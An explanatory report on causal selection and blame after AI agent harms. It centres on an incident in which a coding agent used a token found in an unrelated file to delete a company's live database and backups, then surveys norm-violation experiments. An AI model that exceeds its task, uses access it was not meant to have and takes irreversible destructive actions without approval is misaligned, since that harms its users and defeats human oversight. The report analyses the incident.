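# How people assign causal blame when an AI agent causes harm under permissions a human gave it

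## What is in dispute when an AI agent does harm with access a person gave it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, with limited step-by-step human direction. To be useful, it needs people to give it permissions, such as a login to a company's servers or authority to spend money. Sometimes an agent uses those permissions to do something nobody wanted.

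The developer of an AI agent builds the model or the agent product, the deployer connects it to systems and data, and the user gives it the task. One company may fill more than one of these roles. When the agent does harm, each party has usually done something that was necessary for the harm to happen, yet people tend to name only one or two of these contributions as "the cause". Picking out one or a few of an outcome's many conditions as its cause is called causal selection. This choice affects whom people blame and whom they ask to pay, and therefore who has reason to prevent the next accident.

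### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

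According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers don't use. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that proves a program may act on an account, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also worked for deleting storage. Railway's system carried out the agent's single request without requiring confirmation, and the live data was gone within nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

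PocketOS's newest restorable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, says that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both stated publicly that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper's stepping in on Sunday. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a three-month gap that remained after recovery. That conflicts with Railway's statement that the customer has all its data again, and it probably reflects Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. The harm was therefore a lost weekend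 for PocketOS and its customers, with no permanent loss of records.

Whether the agent broke a rule is a little less clear than most retellings suggest. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the instructions it said it had violated. The most specific one forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent went against the rule's obvious purpose but arguably not its wording. Another instruction, in capitals, was never to guess. Crane wrote that the quoted rules match Cursor's documented instructions to the model and PocketOS's own project rules, which is some reason to believe they existed. The rest of the "confession" deserves less trust. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions, an AI system generates such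 text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. That makes the agent's apology, however fluent, weak evidence of what led to the deletion request.

### What each party said

Crane called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". In faulting Cursor, he cited the guardrails it advertised for destructive commands and a Cursor team member's admission in December 2025 that a mode meant to restrict agents had a critical bug. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected every customer, and he noted that the day before the deletion the company had promoted a way to connect AI agents to its platform. He left the model's own responsibility for another post. He presented his own company mainly as a customer that had followed the vendors' advice and bought the best model on sale.

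Railway's replies gave the agent a larger role in the deletion. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API that lacked the usual delay before deletion. In Railway's longer account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had worked from an interpretation of its task, and that the interpretation drifted. But he also conceded faults on Railway's side. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since given the API the same 48 hours.

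From the agent's makers there was silence. ABC News asked both Cursor and Anthropic for comment and printed no answer from either; The Deep Dive reported that neither had made a public statement. (ABC's story also describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, which is wrong. Cursor is a separate company, and Fortune (2026) reported in June on SpaceX's deal to buy it.)

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited, which affects who is responsible for it. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted, so each one gives full access. Abdelwahab listed four levels of access, from a whole account down to a single project and environment, and said that this token had the widest. Each is partly right. By Abdelwahab's list, PocketOS could have made a token confined to one environment, but the list has no simple token only for managing domains, which is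 what PocketOS wanted. The closest option is a separate scheme for third-party apps with finer permissions. Abdelwahab also admitted that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. PocketOS and Railway therefore share responsibility for the token's broad access, in proportions that depend on how much one expects a small customer to check.

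### Why the but-for test does not settle it

In both law and philosophy, the usual first step in sorting causes is the but-for test. A condition is a but-for cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, with everything else unchanged. The test's result is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different.

| Condition | Party behind it | What would probably have happened otherwise |
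|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a request to delete the volume | Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's model | No deletion |
| The rule against destructive commands was only text for the model to read | Cursor and PocketOS, which wrote the rules | Software that enforced the rule would have blocked the request |
| A token with access to the whole account lay in a file the agent could read | PocketOS, which created and stored it; Railway, which designed the tokens | Railway's system would have refused the request |
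| The API deleted at once, with no confirmation | Railway | A person could have refused or reversed the deletion |
| The backups sat in the same volume as the data | Railway, which put them there; PocketOS, which relied on them | PocketOS could have restored recent data the same day |

Every row passes the but-for test, though two need care. The decision to leave the rule as text, with nothing to enforce it, is a but-for cause. The rule itself is not, since an agent without it could have deleted the database just as easily. The location of the backups passes only for some descriptions of the harm. If they had been stored elsewhere, the agent would still have wiped the live database, but the rental counters would probably have had their bookings on Saturday.

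Other facts pass the test too. Railway held offsite disaster copies all along, so a faster response on Friday evening would have prevented the weekend's disruption. Without the credential mismatch in staging, the agent would have had nothing to fix. Anthropic's training of the model and Crane's founding of the company also pass. The test rules out irrelevant facts but doesn't rank those that remain, so anyone who names one of them "the cause" must choose it on other grounds.

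People and institutions named different causes. Crane named the vendors, and Cooper named the customer's AI together with its token. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an automatic classifier entered "AI" in the field for the entity presented as the main cause of the risk. The same record lists Cursor, its parent Anysphere, and Anthropic as developers, and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. It lists Railway's API only among the implicated systems. Software produced both labels, so they are not evidence of how people judge, but anyone who later counts incidents by cause will find them.

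### Instruction, access and approval

"Permission" can mean at least three things here. An instruction is what someone told the agent it may or may not do. Access is what the agent's credentials let it do. Approval is a person's agreement to one particular action.

PocketOS's agent had instructions to work on a staging task and, on a fair reading, not to destroy anything. It had access to production storage through a token, but PocketOS says it did not know how much the token could access. No person saw the deletion request before it ran, so the agent did not have approval. The deletion was therefore overreach, meaning an action beyond what the user authorised, whether or not the agent's credentials allowed it.

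*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a 2026 essay by the consultant Markus Brinsa, uses the incident to distinguish the first two. Brinsa argues that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been handed, and that access usually determines how much damage is possible. That seems right about damage, but "handed" is too strong. PocketOS made the token for another purpose and left it where the agent could find it, which is a looser way of giving access than typing a password into the agent's settings. People who think PocketOS entrusted the token to the agent will probably judge PocketOS differently from people who think it only left the token within reach.

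A person could have been asked to approve the deletion at two points, in Cursor or in Railway's API. Advice in *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum about another deletion, is to turn off a setting named Auto-Run, or to remove deletion commands from the list that runs automatically, so that the agent asks before running them. Crane does not mention how PocketOS had configured these settings. An ordinary confirmation message from Railway's API might have achieved little, because the agent could have answered it. Crane saw this problem and asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person.

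### Cause, blame and liability

A causal judgment is a claim about what brought the harm about, such as the claim that the token caused the deletion. Blame is the moral judgment that someone is at fault. Liability is the legal duty to answer for the harm, often by paying for it. Crane's post contains all three, sometimes within a few lines of each other. He traced the lost bookings to the way Railway stored backups, called the unconfirmed deletion "indefensible", and wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

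Cause, blame and liability do not always fall on the same party. Storing the token was a but-for cause of the deletion, but if PocketOS had no way of knowing what the token could do, there is not much to blame it for. An employer may be liable for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong itself. The agent's request was plainly a cause, but the agent has no money or legal standing, and it is doubtful that blaming software makes sense, even if people readily do so. Someone can therefore agree that the agent "caused" the outage without thinking that the agent is at fault or that Anthropic should pay. Studies that measure only one of these judgments do not establish the others.

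### Rules, habits and functions

The but-for test can leave a dozen candidate causes, and much of the research suggests that people single out a few of them based on norms, the standards an act can depart from. Prescriptive norms concern what is allowed, statistical norms what is usual, and functional norms how a thing should work. People tend to rate an act as more causal when it breaks a rule.

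The conditions of the PocketOS deletion look quite different from one another by these standards. The agent's request went against a prescriptive norm, at least if the git rule is read for its purpose. It was presumably also unusual, although that depends on how often agents overreach. Railway's instant deletion broke no rule that anyone has cited, and Abdelwahab described it as the behaviour that automated scripts had always relied on. The backups departed only from a functional norm. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists among its caveats that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so the system worked as documented for every customer. But a backup is meant to survive the loss of the original, and Crane was appealing to that function when he objected that these were not backups at all.

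On 13 April, eleven days before the incident, another Railway customer deleted a volume of live data through the same API call. No one has said that an AI agent was involved. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer's post on Railway's help forum, explains that two volumes were in conflict and the wrong one was deleted. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. The same safeguard was missing in both cases. The customer described a personal mistake and got one reply, while Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Comparing the two cases cannot isolate the effect of the AI agent, because Crane's case also involved a broken rule, a stray token and a founder willing to publish the whole story. To find out which of these differences changes people's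 judgment, researchers ask participants to judge vignettes, which are short invented stories, and alter one feature at a time.

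## Why does an act that breaks a rule look more like the cause?

The best-known vignette in this research, from a 2008 experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, is about permission. Participants read about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, even though the receptionist has repeatedly emailed reminders of the rule. One Monday morning, an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

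Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had. The relevant difference is that only the professor broke a rule. Neither the but-for test nor habit explains the result, because the receptionist would have had a pen if either person had left one, and assistants and professors in the story both usually take pens. When Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) rewrote the story so that professors could take pens too, participants were significantly less inclined to call the professor the cause.

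People rate an act as more causal when it departs from a norm, an effect called abnormal inflation. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two other studies that trace the effect to the rule itself. In one, professors always took pens and assistants never did, so the assistant's act was the unusual one, but participants still tended to name the professor as the cause. In the other, which dealt with abortion and euthanasia, participants with opposing moral views reached opposing causal judgments about the person who acted. Causal judgments therefore seem to depend on the norms that the person judging accepts. Someone who reads the PocketOS agent's git rule narrowly should see the deletion request as less of a cause than someone who reads the rule for its purpose, even if they agree on all the facts.

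### Two employees and a shared computer

An experiment about computer access is closer to the case of an agent with credentials. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) described two employees, Alice and Zoe, who sometimes log in to their company's central computer. Nobody knows that the computer sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. One day Alice and Zoe both log in at 9 a.m., and the email goes out. Participants were asked who caused the email to be sent, and could answer Alice, Zoe, both, neither or not sure.

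With no rule in the story, 81.5% answered "both". In another version, company policy lets only Alice log in during the morning and only Zoe in the afternoon, so that someone is always free to answer the phone. Zoe logs in at 9 a.m. anyway. In this version, 74 of 92 participants (80%) named Zoe alone and 12% named both, even though the policy had nothing to do with the email. If people judge AI agents in the same way, an agent that ignored an instruction about its working hours, for example, could look like the sole cause of a deletion that the instruction was never meant to prevent.

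The order of events also mattered. When nobody broke a rule and one employee logged in half an hour after the other, only about 40% answered "both", and about 44% named the later person alone. An agent's command usually comes after people have set up its access, so its place in the sequence probably makes it look more causal. The cases differ, though, because Alice's login did not make Zoe's possible, whereas a grant of access creates the opportunity for the command. Reuter and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to name both human actions when the first created the opportunity for the second. The rule mattered more than the order, since 62.7% still named Zoe alone when she broke the policy first and Alice logged in later.

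Reuter and colleagues also tested a different outcome, in which the double login deleted emails with important customer information. When both employees logged in together without breaking a rule, the share of participants answering "neither" rose from 11.1% to 43.2%, and "both" fell to 48.6%. Many people seem willing to say that nobody caused an unforeseen accident if everyone involved followed the rules. But when Zoe had broken the policy, most participants named her whatever the outcome. A broken rule can therefore affect whether people name anyone, as well as whom they name.

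### How one party's breach lowers another's rating

Alice did the same thing in both versions, but most participants counted her as a cause only when Zoe had permission. This effect, in which people rate one party's act as less causal when another party's act departs from a norm, is called causal superseding, after the legal idea of a superseding cause. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) measured it in four experiments in *Causal superseding*. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Suzy caused the motion detector to go off" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

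One of the experiments adapted the shared computer. Suzy was allowed to use it at nine, and Billy's permission varied between versions. Suzy's average rating was 4.12 when Billy had permission and 2.13 when he did not, while Billy's rose from 3.97 to 5.98. Suzy's rating also fell when Billy lacked permission, from 4.27 to 2.90, in a case where the double login deleted emails that contained viruses. Nobody needs protection from blame for a good outcome, so that drop is hard to explain as an attempt to shield an innocent person.

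Kominsky and colleagues explain superseding by the counterfactuals people imagine. When Billy breaks a rule by logging in, people readily imagine him obeying it. Suzy would then have logged in alone and nothing would have happened, so her login seems to have mattered only because of his. If Billy was allowed to log in, people have less reason to imagine that he hadn't, and Suzy's login seems enough to produce the outcome.

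This account, unlike a general dislike of rule-breakers, predicts that Billy's breach should not change Suzy's rating if her act would have been enough by itself. The researchers tested this with a motion detector in an office. In some versions it goes off only when two people enter at once, and in others one person is enough. Billy's breach lowered Suzy's rating when the detector required two people but barely changed it when one was enough.

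### When either act would have been enough

Icard and colleagues then asked about the rule-breaker in stories of both types. Breaking a rule raised Billy's rating when the outcome required both acts, as in the pen story, but lowered it when either act would have been enough. They call this reversal abnormal deflation, and they found it for unlikely events too.

The table shows their average ratings beside those of Kominsky and colleagues, who collected the figures for Suzy and the coin flip. In each pair, the first number is for the version in which everything was permitted or likely, and the second is for the version with the change.

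| What participants rated | What changed | Both acts necessary | Either act enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billy's act | Billy breaks a rule | 3.37 → 5.61 | 4.18 → 3.25 |
| An event | The event becomes unlikely | 4.58 → 5.58 | 4.67 → 3.89 |
| Suzy's act | Billy breaks a rule | 4.11 → 2.46 | 4.62 → 4.53 |
| A coin flip | A dice roll becomes unlikely | 5.19 → 2.88 | 4.27 → 4.46 |

The reversal is hard to square with the idea that people simply exaggerate the causal role of whoever behaved badly, since here the person who behaved badly got the lower rating. (Other explanations of abnormal inflation, based on blame or on how participants understand the question, remain in play.)

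Most AI incidents like the PocketOS one belong in the column where both acts are necessary, because the harm requires both valid access and a command that uses it. The other column would apply if, for example, an engineer and an agent each sent a valid command to delete the same volume. People might then see the agent as less of a cause if it lacked permission, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the pen story.

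### The necessity/sufficiency model

Icard and colleagues built a model that produces all of these patterns from one procedure. In the model, F (for focal) is the act that a person is judging, and A (for alternate) is the other act. Each equals 1 if the act happens in an imagined version of events and 0 if it doesn't.

The person first imagines the situation either with F or without it. If F is absent, they check whether F was *necessary*, meaning that the outcome disappears when everything else stays as it actually was. If F is present, they check whether F was *sufficient*, meaning that the outcome still follows when the other act is free to vary. They repeat this a few times, and the causal strength of F is the share of checks that come out positive.

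P(F=1) stands for how readily people imagine F happening. This depends partly on how likely they think F was, but also on norms, because people are more inclined to imagine others doing what they ought to do. A forbidden act, such as the professors taking pens, therefore gets a low P(F=1) even if everyone does it.

When the outcome requires both acts, the necessity check always succeeds, because removing F always removes the outcome. The sufficiency check succeeds only if the person also imagines A happening. Weighting each check by how often the person makes it gives:

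causal strength of F = P(F=0) + P(F=1) × P(A=1)

If F breaks a rule, P(F=1) falls. The person then checks F for necessity more often, and F always passes that check, so its causal strength rises. This effect is called abnormal inflation. In causal superseding, A breaks a rule and P(A=1) falls, so F fails more of its sufficiency checks and its causal strength falls.

If either act would have been enough for the outcome, removing F no longer prevents it, since A still happened. F therefore always fails the necessity check and always passes the sufficiency check, so the formula reduces to P(F=1). A forbidden act now scores lower than a permitted one, and there is no superseding because the formula no longer includes the other act.

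The experiments tested whether ratings follow this pattern, but did not observe anyone sampling possibilities. Icard and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the formula could hold even if people do not sample possibilities, if P were replaced by some other measure of how normal an act is.

### A command and a grant of access

Suppose that deleting a database requires both an agent's command to delete it (F) and a person's decision to give the agent access to it (A). For illustration, let P be 0.6 for an allowed act and 0.1 for a forbidden one.

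If both acts are allowed, the command and the grant each have a strength of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.76. If the agent breaks an instruction, the command's strength rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.96. The grant's strength falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.46, although the person who made it did nothing different. If the agent follows its instructions but the person breaks security policy by granting the access, the grant's strength is 0.96 and the command's is 0.46. If both break rules, each act has a strength of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.91.

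| Who breaks a rule | Strength of the agent's command | Strength of the grant of access |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The agent | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| The person granting access | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.91 |

This extends the model to AI agents, which the experiments did not test. Participants judged people, wires, coin flips and the like. The stories also mostly involve two acts that happen side by side, such as taking two pens, and the formula treats the acts as independent. A person usually gives an agent access so that it will act, which makes it harder to imagine the grant without the command. The model fits better when the agent finds a credential that someone left within reach for another purpose, as at PocketOS.

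Real incidents also tend to have more than two necessary conditions. In the model, testing whether one act is sufficient then means imagining all the other acts happening together, so the last term of the formula becomes a product. With five necessary acts at 0.6 each, every act has a strength of about 0.48. If only the agent breaks a rule, the strength of its command rises to 0.91, while that of each other act falls to 0.41. The agent still stands out, but almost entirely because its own strength rises. This is a calculation, not experimental evidence, but it suggests that the large superseding effects in two-person stories may shrink in a complicated accident.

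Even so, the two-act case is a reason to pay attention to how companies describe an incident. Under the model, readers who accept the Railway chief executive's phrase "rogue customer AI" should see the agent as more of a cause and Railway's design as less of one, whether or not the chief executive intended that effect.

### When both parties break a rule

The last row of the table shows a prediction that nobody had in mind when the model was built to explain inflation and superseding. One party's wrongdoing should raise that party's own rating more when the other party has also done wrong. If the grant is within policy, the agent's breach raises the rating of its command by 0.20, from 0.76 to 0.96. If the grant also breaks policy, the same breach raises it by 0.45, from 0.46 to 0.91. Superseding should be weaker when both parties have done wrong. The agent's breach lowers the grant's rating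 by 0.30 if the grant followed policy, but by only 0.05 if it broke policy.

Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested this with 1,000 participants and five stories about two people, Sam and Brook. In one story, a library has two copies of a new book, and Sam and Brook each take one. Each either checks the book out or, if barred from borrowing by late fees, slips it into a bag. Participants rated whether Sam caused the library to have no copies left.

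Breaking a rule raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points on the seven-point scale when Brook had followed the rules, and by 2.75 when Brook had broken them as well. Brook's breach lowered Sam's rating by 0.88 when Sam had followed the rules and by 0.43 when Sam had not. (These are regression estimates. Some of the averages in the text of the preprint appear to be swapped, since they contradict the sentences around them.)

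Both differences go in the direction the model predicts, but they are modest. The evidence from this study alone is not overwhelming, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly and the p-value for the interaction is 0.019. If the model's scale is stretched to seven points, the illustrative values of 0.6 and 0.1 would imply a gap of 1.5 points between the two inflation effects. Gill and colleagues found a gap of 0.45, so the numbers in the worked example are only a guide to direction.

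A second study, with 3,000 participants, gives the prediction firmer support. It used norms of proper functioning instead of moral rules. In one story, a machine buzzes if a red wire and a black wire touch its battery at the same time, and the study varied whether each wire was supposed to be there. The other story was about an alien's organs. Inflation was 0.98 when the other part worked properly and 1.55 when it didn't. Superseding was 1.49 when the part being judged worked properly and 0.92 when it didn't. The researchers excluded another 2,060 people, a large number, for failing a comprehension question or sharing an internet address with another participant, but the pattern matches the first study's.

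The wires are useful for thinking about AI incidents because they have no intentions and nobody would think they are wicked, yet people still treated a misplaced wire as more of a cause. This suggests that people can see a component such as PocketOS's backups as a cause because it failed to do its job, even when no one broke a rule in building it.

### Why causation is not a fixed sum

When people see the agent as more of a cause, they don't necessarily see the company as less of one. Superseding looks like evidence that people divide a fixed amount of causation between the two, but the results of Gill and colleagues rule out the simplest form of that view.

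A fixed total cannot produce these ratings. If the total were fixed, Brook would lose whatever Sam gained by breaking a rule. Sam gains 2.75 points when Brook has also broken a rule and 2.30 when Brook has not, so Brook should lose more when Brook has broken a rule. Instead, Brook loses less, 0.43 points against 0.88. Participants rated only Sam, but the stories give the two people matching roles, so the figures for superseding show how either person's rating changes when the other breaks a rule.

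The worked example shows the same pattern, with the two strengths adding up to 1.52 when nobody breaks a rule, 1.42 when one party does and 1.82 when both do. If people judge AI incidents this way, evidence that a company broke its own security policy will mostly add a second prominent cause and do little to make a rule-breaking agent look less causal. A company that followed its policy has more to gain from pointing to the agent's breach, because superseding is strongest for parties who followed the rules.

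Gill and colleagues also mention research by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2021) in which participants were told what had caused an outcome and inferred from that which norms were in force. People who read in a headline that an agent caused an outage may therefore assume that the agent broke a rule, before they have seen any rule.

### Unlikely acts and standing access

AI agents do many unusual things that don't break any stated rule. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) used a game of chance to measure how much rarity matters by itself. Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar only if he gets a green ball from the left box and a blue one from the right. He draws both and wins. The researchers varied the share of winning balls in each box from 10% to 100% and asked 999 people how far they agreed that drawing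 the green ball caused the win.

People rated the green ball as more causal when green balls were rarer, and as less causal when blue balls were rarer. The first effect is inflation and the second is superseding, and here both appeared without anyone doing anything wrong. In a second experiment, with 1,013 people, either ball was enough to win, and participants rated the green ball as *less* causal when it was rarer. They also rated it as slightly less causal when the blue ball was more common. Earlier studies had not found this effect, and it came mostly from cases where a blue ball was certain.

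Certainty also mattered in the first experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the green ball got an average causal rating of 0.27 when Joe was certain to draw it, but the trend across the other cases predicted at least 0.41. When he was certain to draw the blue ball, the green ball got 0.70, but the trend predicted at most 0.55. People seem to treat a condition that was always going to hold as background, just as they overlook oxygen when asked what caused a fire.

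People may overlook standing access in the same way. If a token has been in a file for months and works at any hour, its availability is nearly certain by the time an agent uses it, so the agent's command could look like the cause even if it broke no rule. Access that someone granted on the morning of the accident would be harder to overlook. Judgments should also depend on how common people think such commands are. If agents were known to delete databases every week, another deletion would seem less abnormal, and the decision to give an agent that much access might stand out more.

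But rarity seems to influence people less than rule-breaking does. In experiments by Icard and colleagues, when both acts were necessary for the outcome, breaking a rule added about 2.2 points to an act's causal rating, and being unlikely added 1.0. The two experiments used different stories, so the comparison is rough.

The necessity/sufficiency model's predictions correlated fairly well with the ratings that Morris and colleagues collected (0.73 when both balls were necessary and 0.64 when either was enough). But when a green ball is certain, the formula reduces to P(A=1), which predicts that ratings will climb steadily as blue balls become more common, and people's ratings hardly changed. Gill and colleagues also searched these data for the interaction they had found with broken rules and saw no sign of it. Either the interaction is particular to rules and functions, or people reason differently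 when they see exact proportions.

### Naming several causes at once

So far participants have mostly rated one act at a time, but an explanation can name a combination, such as "the agent's command and the stray token". Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) found in *Plural Causes* that people don't judge a combination by adding up or averaging their views of its parts.

Their first experiment used three urns, which gave a player a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of drawing a coloured ball. The player needs two coloured balls to win and draws three. The 356 participants in the analysis gave the 5% and 95% draws about the same rating when asked about each alone. If they judged pairs by combining their ratings of the single draws, they should have rated "5% and 50%" about the same as "50% and 95%". They rated "50% and 95%", the pair that usually goes with winning, clearly higher, so they appear to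 have judged that pair as a single unit.

Participants in this experiment generally preferred pairs to single draws. A second experiment, with 311 people, showed that people wanted the causes in an explanation to belong to the same route to the outcome. Here the player could win with two purple balls or with two yellow ones. In one round the player drew both purple balls and only one of the yellow ones. Most participants gave the purple pair the highest possible rating, and adding the yellow ball, which did not help the player win, lowered the rating. In another round the player drew all four balls. Pairs of the same colour averaged 7.02 on a nine-point scale, and mixed pairs averaged 4.90.

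By that standard, "the command and the token" is a natural explanation of the PocketOS deletion, because the two worked together. Adding the credential mismatch that prompted the agent to act might improve the explanation or clutter it, depending on how people picture the chain of events. *Plural Causes* does not settle which, because its games had no broken rules and no one to hold responsible.

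Konuk and colleagues also compared the necessity/sufficiency model with a rival, the counterfactual effect size model, which measures how closely an act and an outcome go together across the possibilities that a person imagines. The rival fit the ratings better overall in both experiments, although the necessity/sufficiency model did slightly better on pairs in the first. Neither model could explain the rounds that the player lost without an added assumption about how people represent losing. The broken-rule experiments favour the necessity/sufficiency model. When Gill and colleagues ran both models over 1,944 combinations of values, it predicted the interaction they had observed in all of them, while the rival did so in only 47%. Both models predict inflation and superseding when an outcome requires two acts, so those effects are better supported than any particular formula for their size.

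In the first urn experiment, participants who had already rated the pairs gave lower ratings to the single draws that followed. After an AI incident, someone who first hears how the agent's command and the company's token combined may therefore be less willing to accept either one as "the cause" than someone asked about the agent straight away.

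## Which explanation of the effect is right, and is the effect an error?

People rate an act as more causal when it breaks a rule, but we can't tell why from the ratings alone. The broken rule might change which alternatives people imagine, make them want to blame someone, or affect what they take the word "caused" to mean. These explanations predict the same ratings for most stories in which one person breaks a rule and another doesn't. Their predictions differ for machines and for people who didn't know the rule, and an AI agent can resemble either one.

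### Imagining what should have happened

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) argues that people consider only a few of the countless ways an outcome could have been different, and that norms guide which ones they consider. In the paper's example, a student who got an F would have avoided it if she had drunk less the night before the test, or if a lion had eaten the teacher. When something abnormal happens, people imagine something more normal in its place, but they seldom imagine something abnormal in place of something normal.

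Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which participants read about a truck driver who runs a red light and kills Mr Jones, who is on his way home. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to wish Jones had left work at his regular time if he had left early, and that he had gone the usual way if he had taken a scenic route.

On this counterfactual account, readers of the pen story imagine that the professor had not taken a pen, see that the problem disappears, and call him the cause. They may never do the same for the assistant. The necessity/sufficiency model is a later, mathematical version of the same idea.

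The account doesn't require anyone to be at fault for the outcome, so it should also apply to good outcomes and to objects. Hitchcock and Knobe tested both with 3,422 people, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. In one story, a patient can get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both approve it. Hospital policy forbids the drug for this condition because of its side effects, but the doctor approves it anyway and the patient recovers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the doctor's decision 3.9 as a cause of the recovery and the pharmacist's 2.5. A wish to blame the doctor is unlikely to explain why people gave him more credit for a good outcome.

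The other was an earlier version of the story about two wires and a battery. Participants rated the misplaced wire 4.9 and the wire that belonged there 2.7. The philosophers had the same preferences in both stories, which makes it less likely that participants were simply confusing causation with blame.

### Wanting someone to blame

According to the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, people react badly to someone, want to blame them, and exaggerate their causal role to justify the blame. They don't first work out what the person did and then decide whether to blame them.

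Güver and Kneer (2025) review the evidence for this in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*. In an experiment by Alicke (1992), a driver speeds home and hits another car. Participants saw the driver as more of a cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present. But replications by Justin Sytsma found that people also thought the cocaine driver was worse at driving, which is relevant to a crash.

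Güver and Kneer therefore looked for broken rules that have no bearing on the harm. In one of their stories, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are hurt. In another story, Mark leaves rubbish bags outside his apartment building, and sparks from a construction crew's saw set them alight.

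The table shows how much more causal Mark seemed when he broke a rule than when there was no rule. The unit is Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Some participants read only one version, while others compared two on the same page.

| Rule that Mark broke | One version | Two versions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Festival: no smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Festival: no going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
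| Festival: everyone wears a green cap, for a world record attempt | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Fire: no objects near the entrance | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Fire: blue rubbish bags only | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Fire: bags tied with a sailor's knot | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Participants who read one version rated Mark as more of a cause even if he had only gone without a cap. This result is hard to explain with the counterfactual account, because Mark would still have been smoking if he had worn a cap. Reuter and colleagues' shared-computer experiment doesn't pose this problem, because obeying its login policy would have prevented the email.

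Güver and Kneer tested whether participants saw a rule-breaker as more of a cause because they thought someone who ignores rules is careless and should have seen the accident coming. They stopped the rubbish-bag story before the fire and asked how foreseeable an injury was. Using the wrong colour of bag made almost no difference to the answers (d = 0.03). Once participants learned of the fire, however, they rated the man with the wrong bags as more of a cause (d = 0.71).

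This is good evidence that blame can distort causal judgments, but it doesn't show that the whole effect is a distortion. When participants compared two versions, most still thought that breaking a relevant rule made a difference. Güver and Kneer suggest that defenders of the bias account could call this a bias that persists after reflection. That is possible, but the account becomes hard to test if an effect supports it whether or not the effect disappears on reflection.

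The researchers also found that blame ratings statistically accounted for the effect of every type of rule on causal ratings. Since the same people gave both ratings, this cannot establish that the blame came first. The researchers did not ask participants whether obeying the irrelevant rule would have made the accident less likely. Güver and Kneer acknowledge this gap and call their evidence against the counterfactual account preliminary.

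### Hearing "caused" as "is answerable for"

The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that knowing someone broke a rule may not change people's view of the causal facts. "Who caused it?" can mean either "How did it come about?" or "Who is accountable for it?" A manager who asks who caused an outage often means the second, and in that case an employee who names the rule-breaker answers sensibly.

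If this accountability explanation is right, the effect should fade when researchers make clear that they are asking about the mechanism. Samland and Waldmann (2015) tested this in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* by letting participants learn what caused what over a series of trials, and norms then no longer influenced their causal judgments. Danks, Rose and Machery (2014) also report that moral considerations leave some types of causal thinking unaffected. An engineer who has watched an agent over thousands of runs might therefore answer differently from someone who has read one news story about it.

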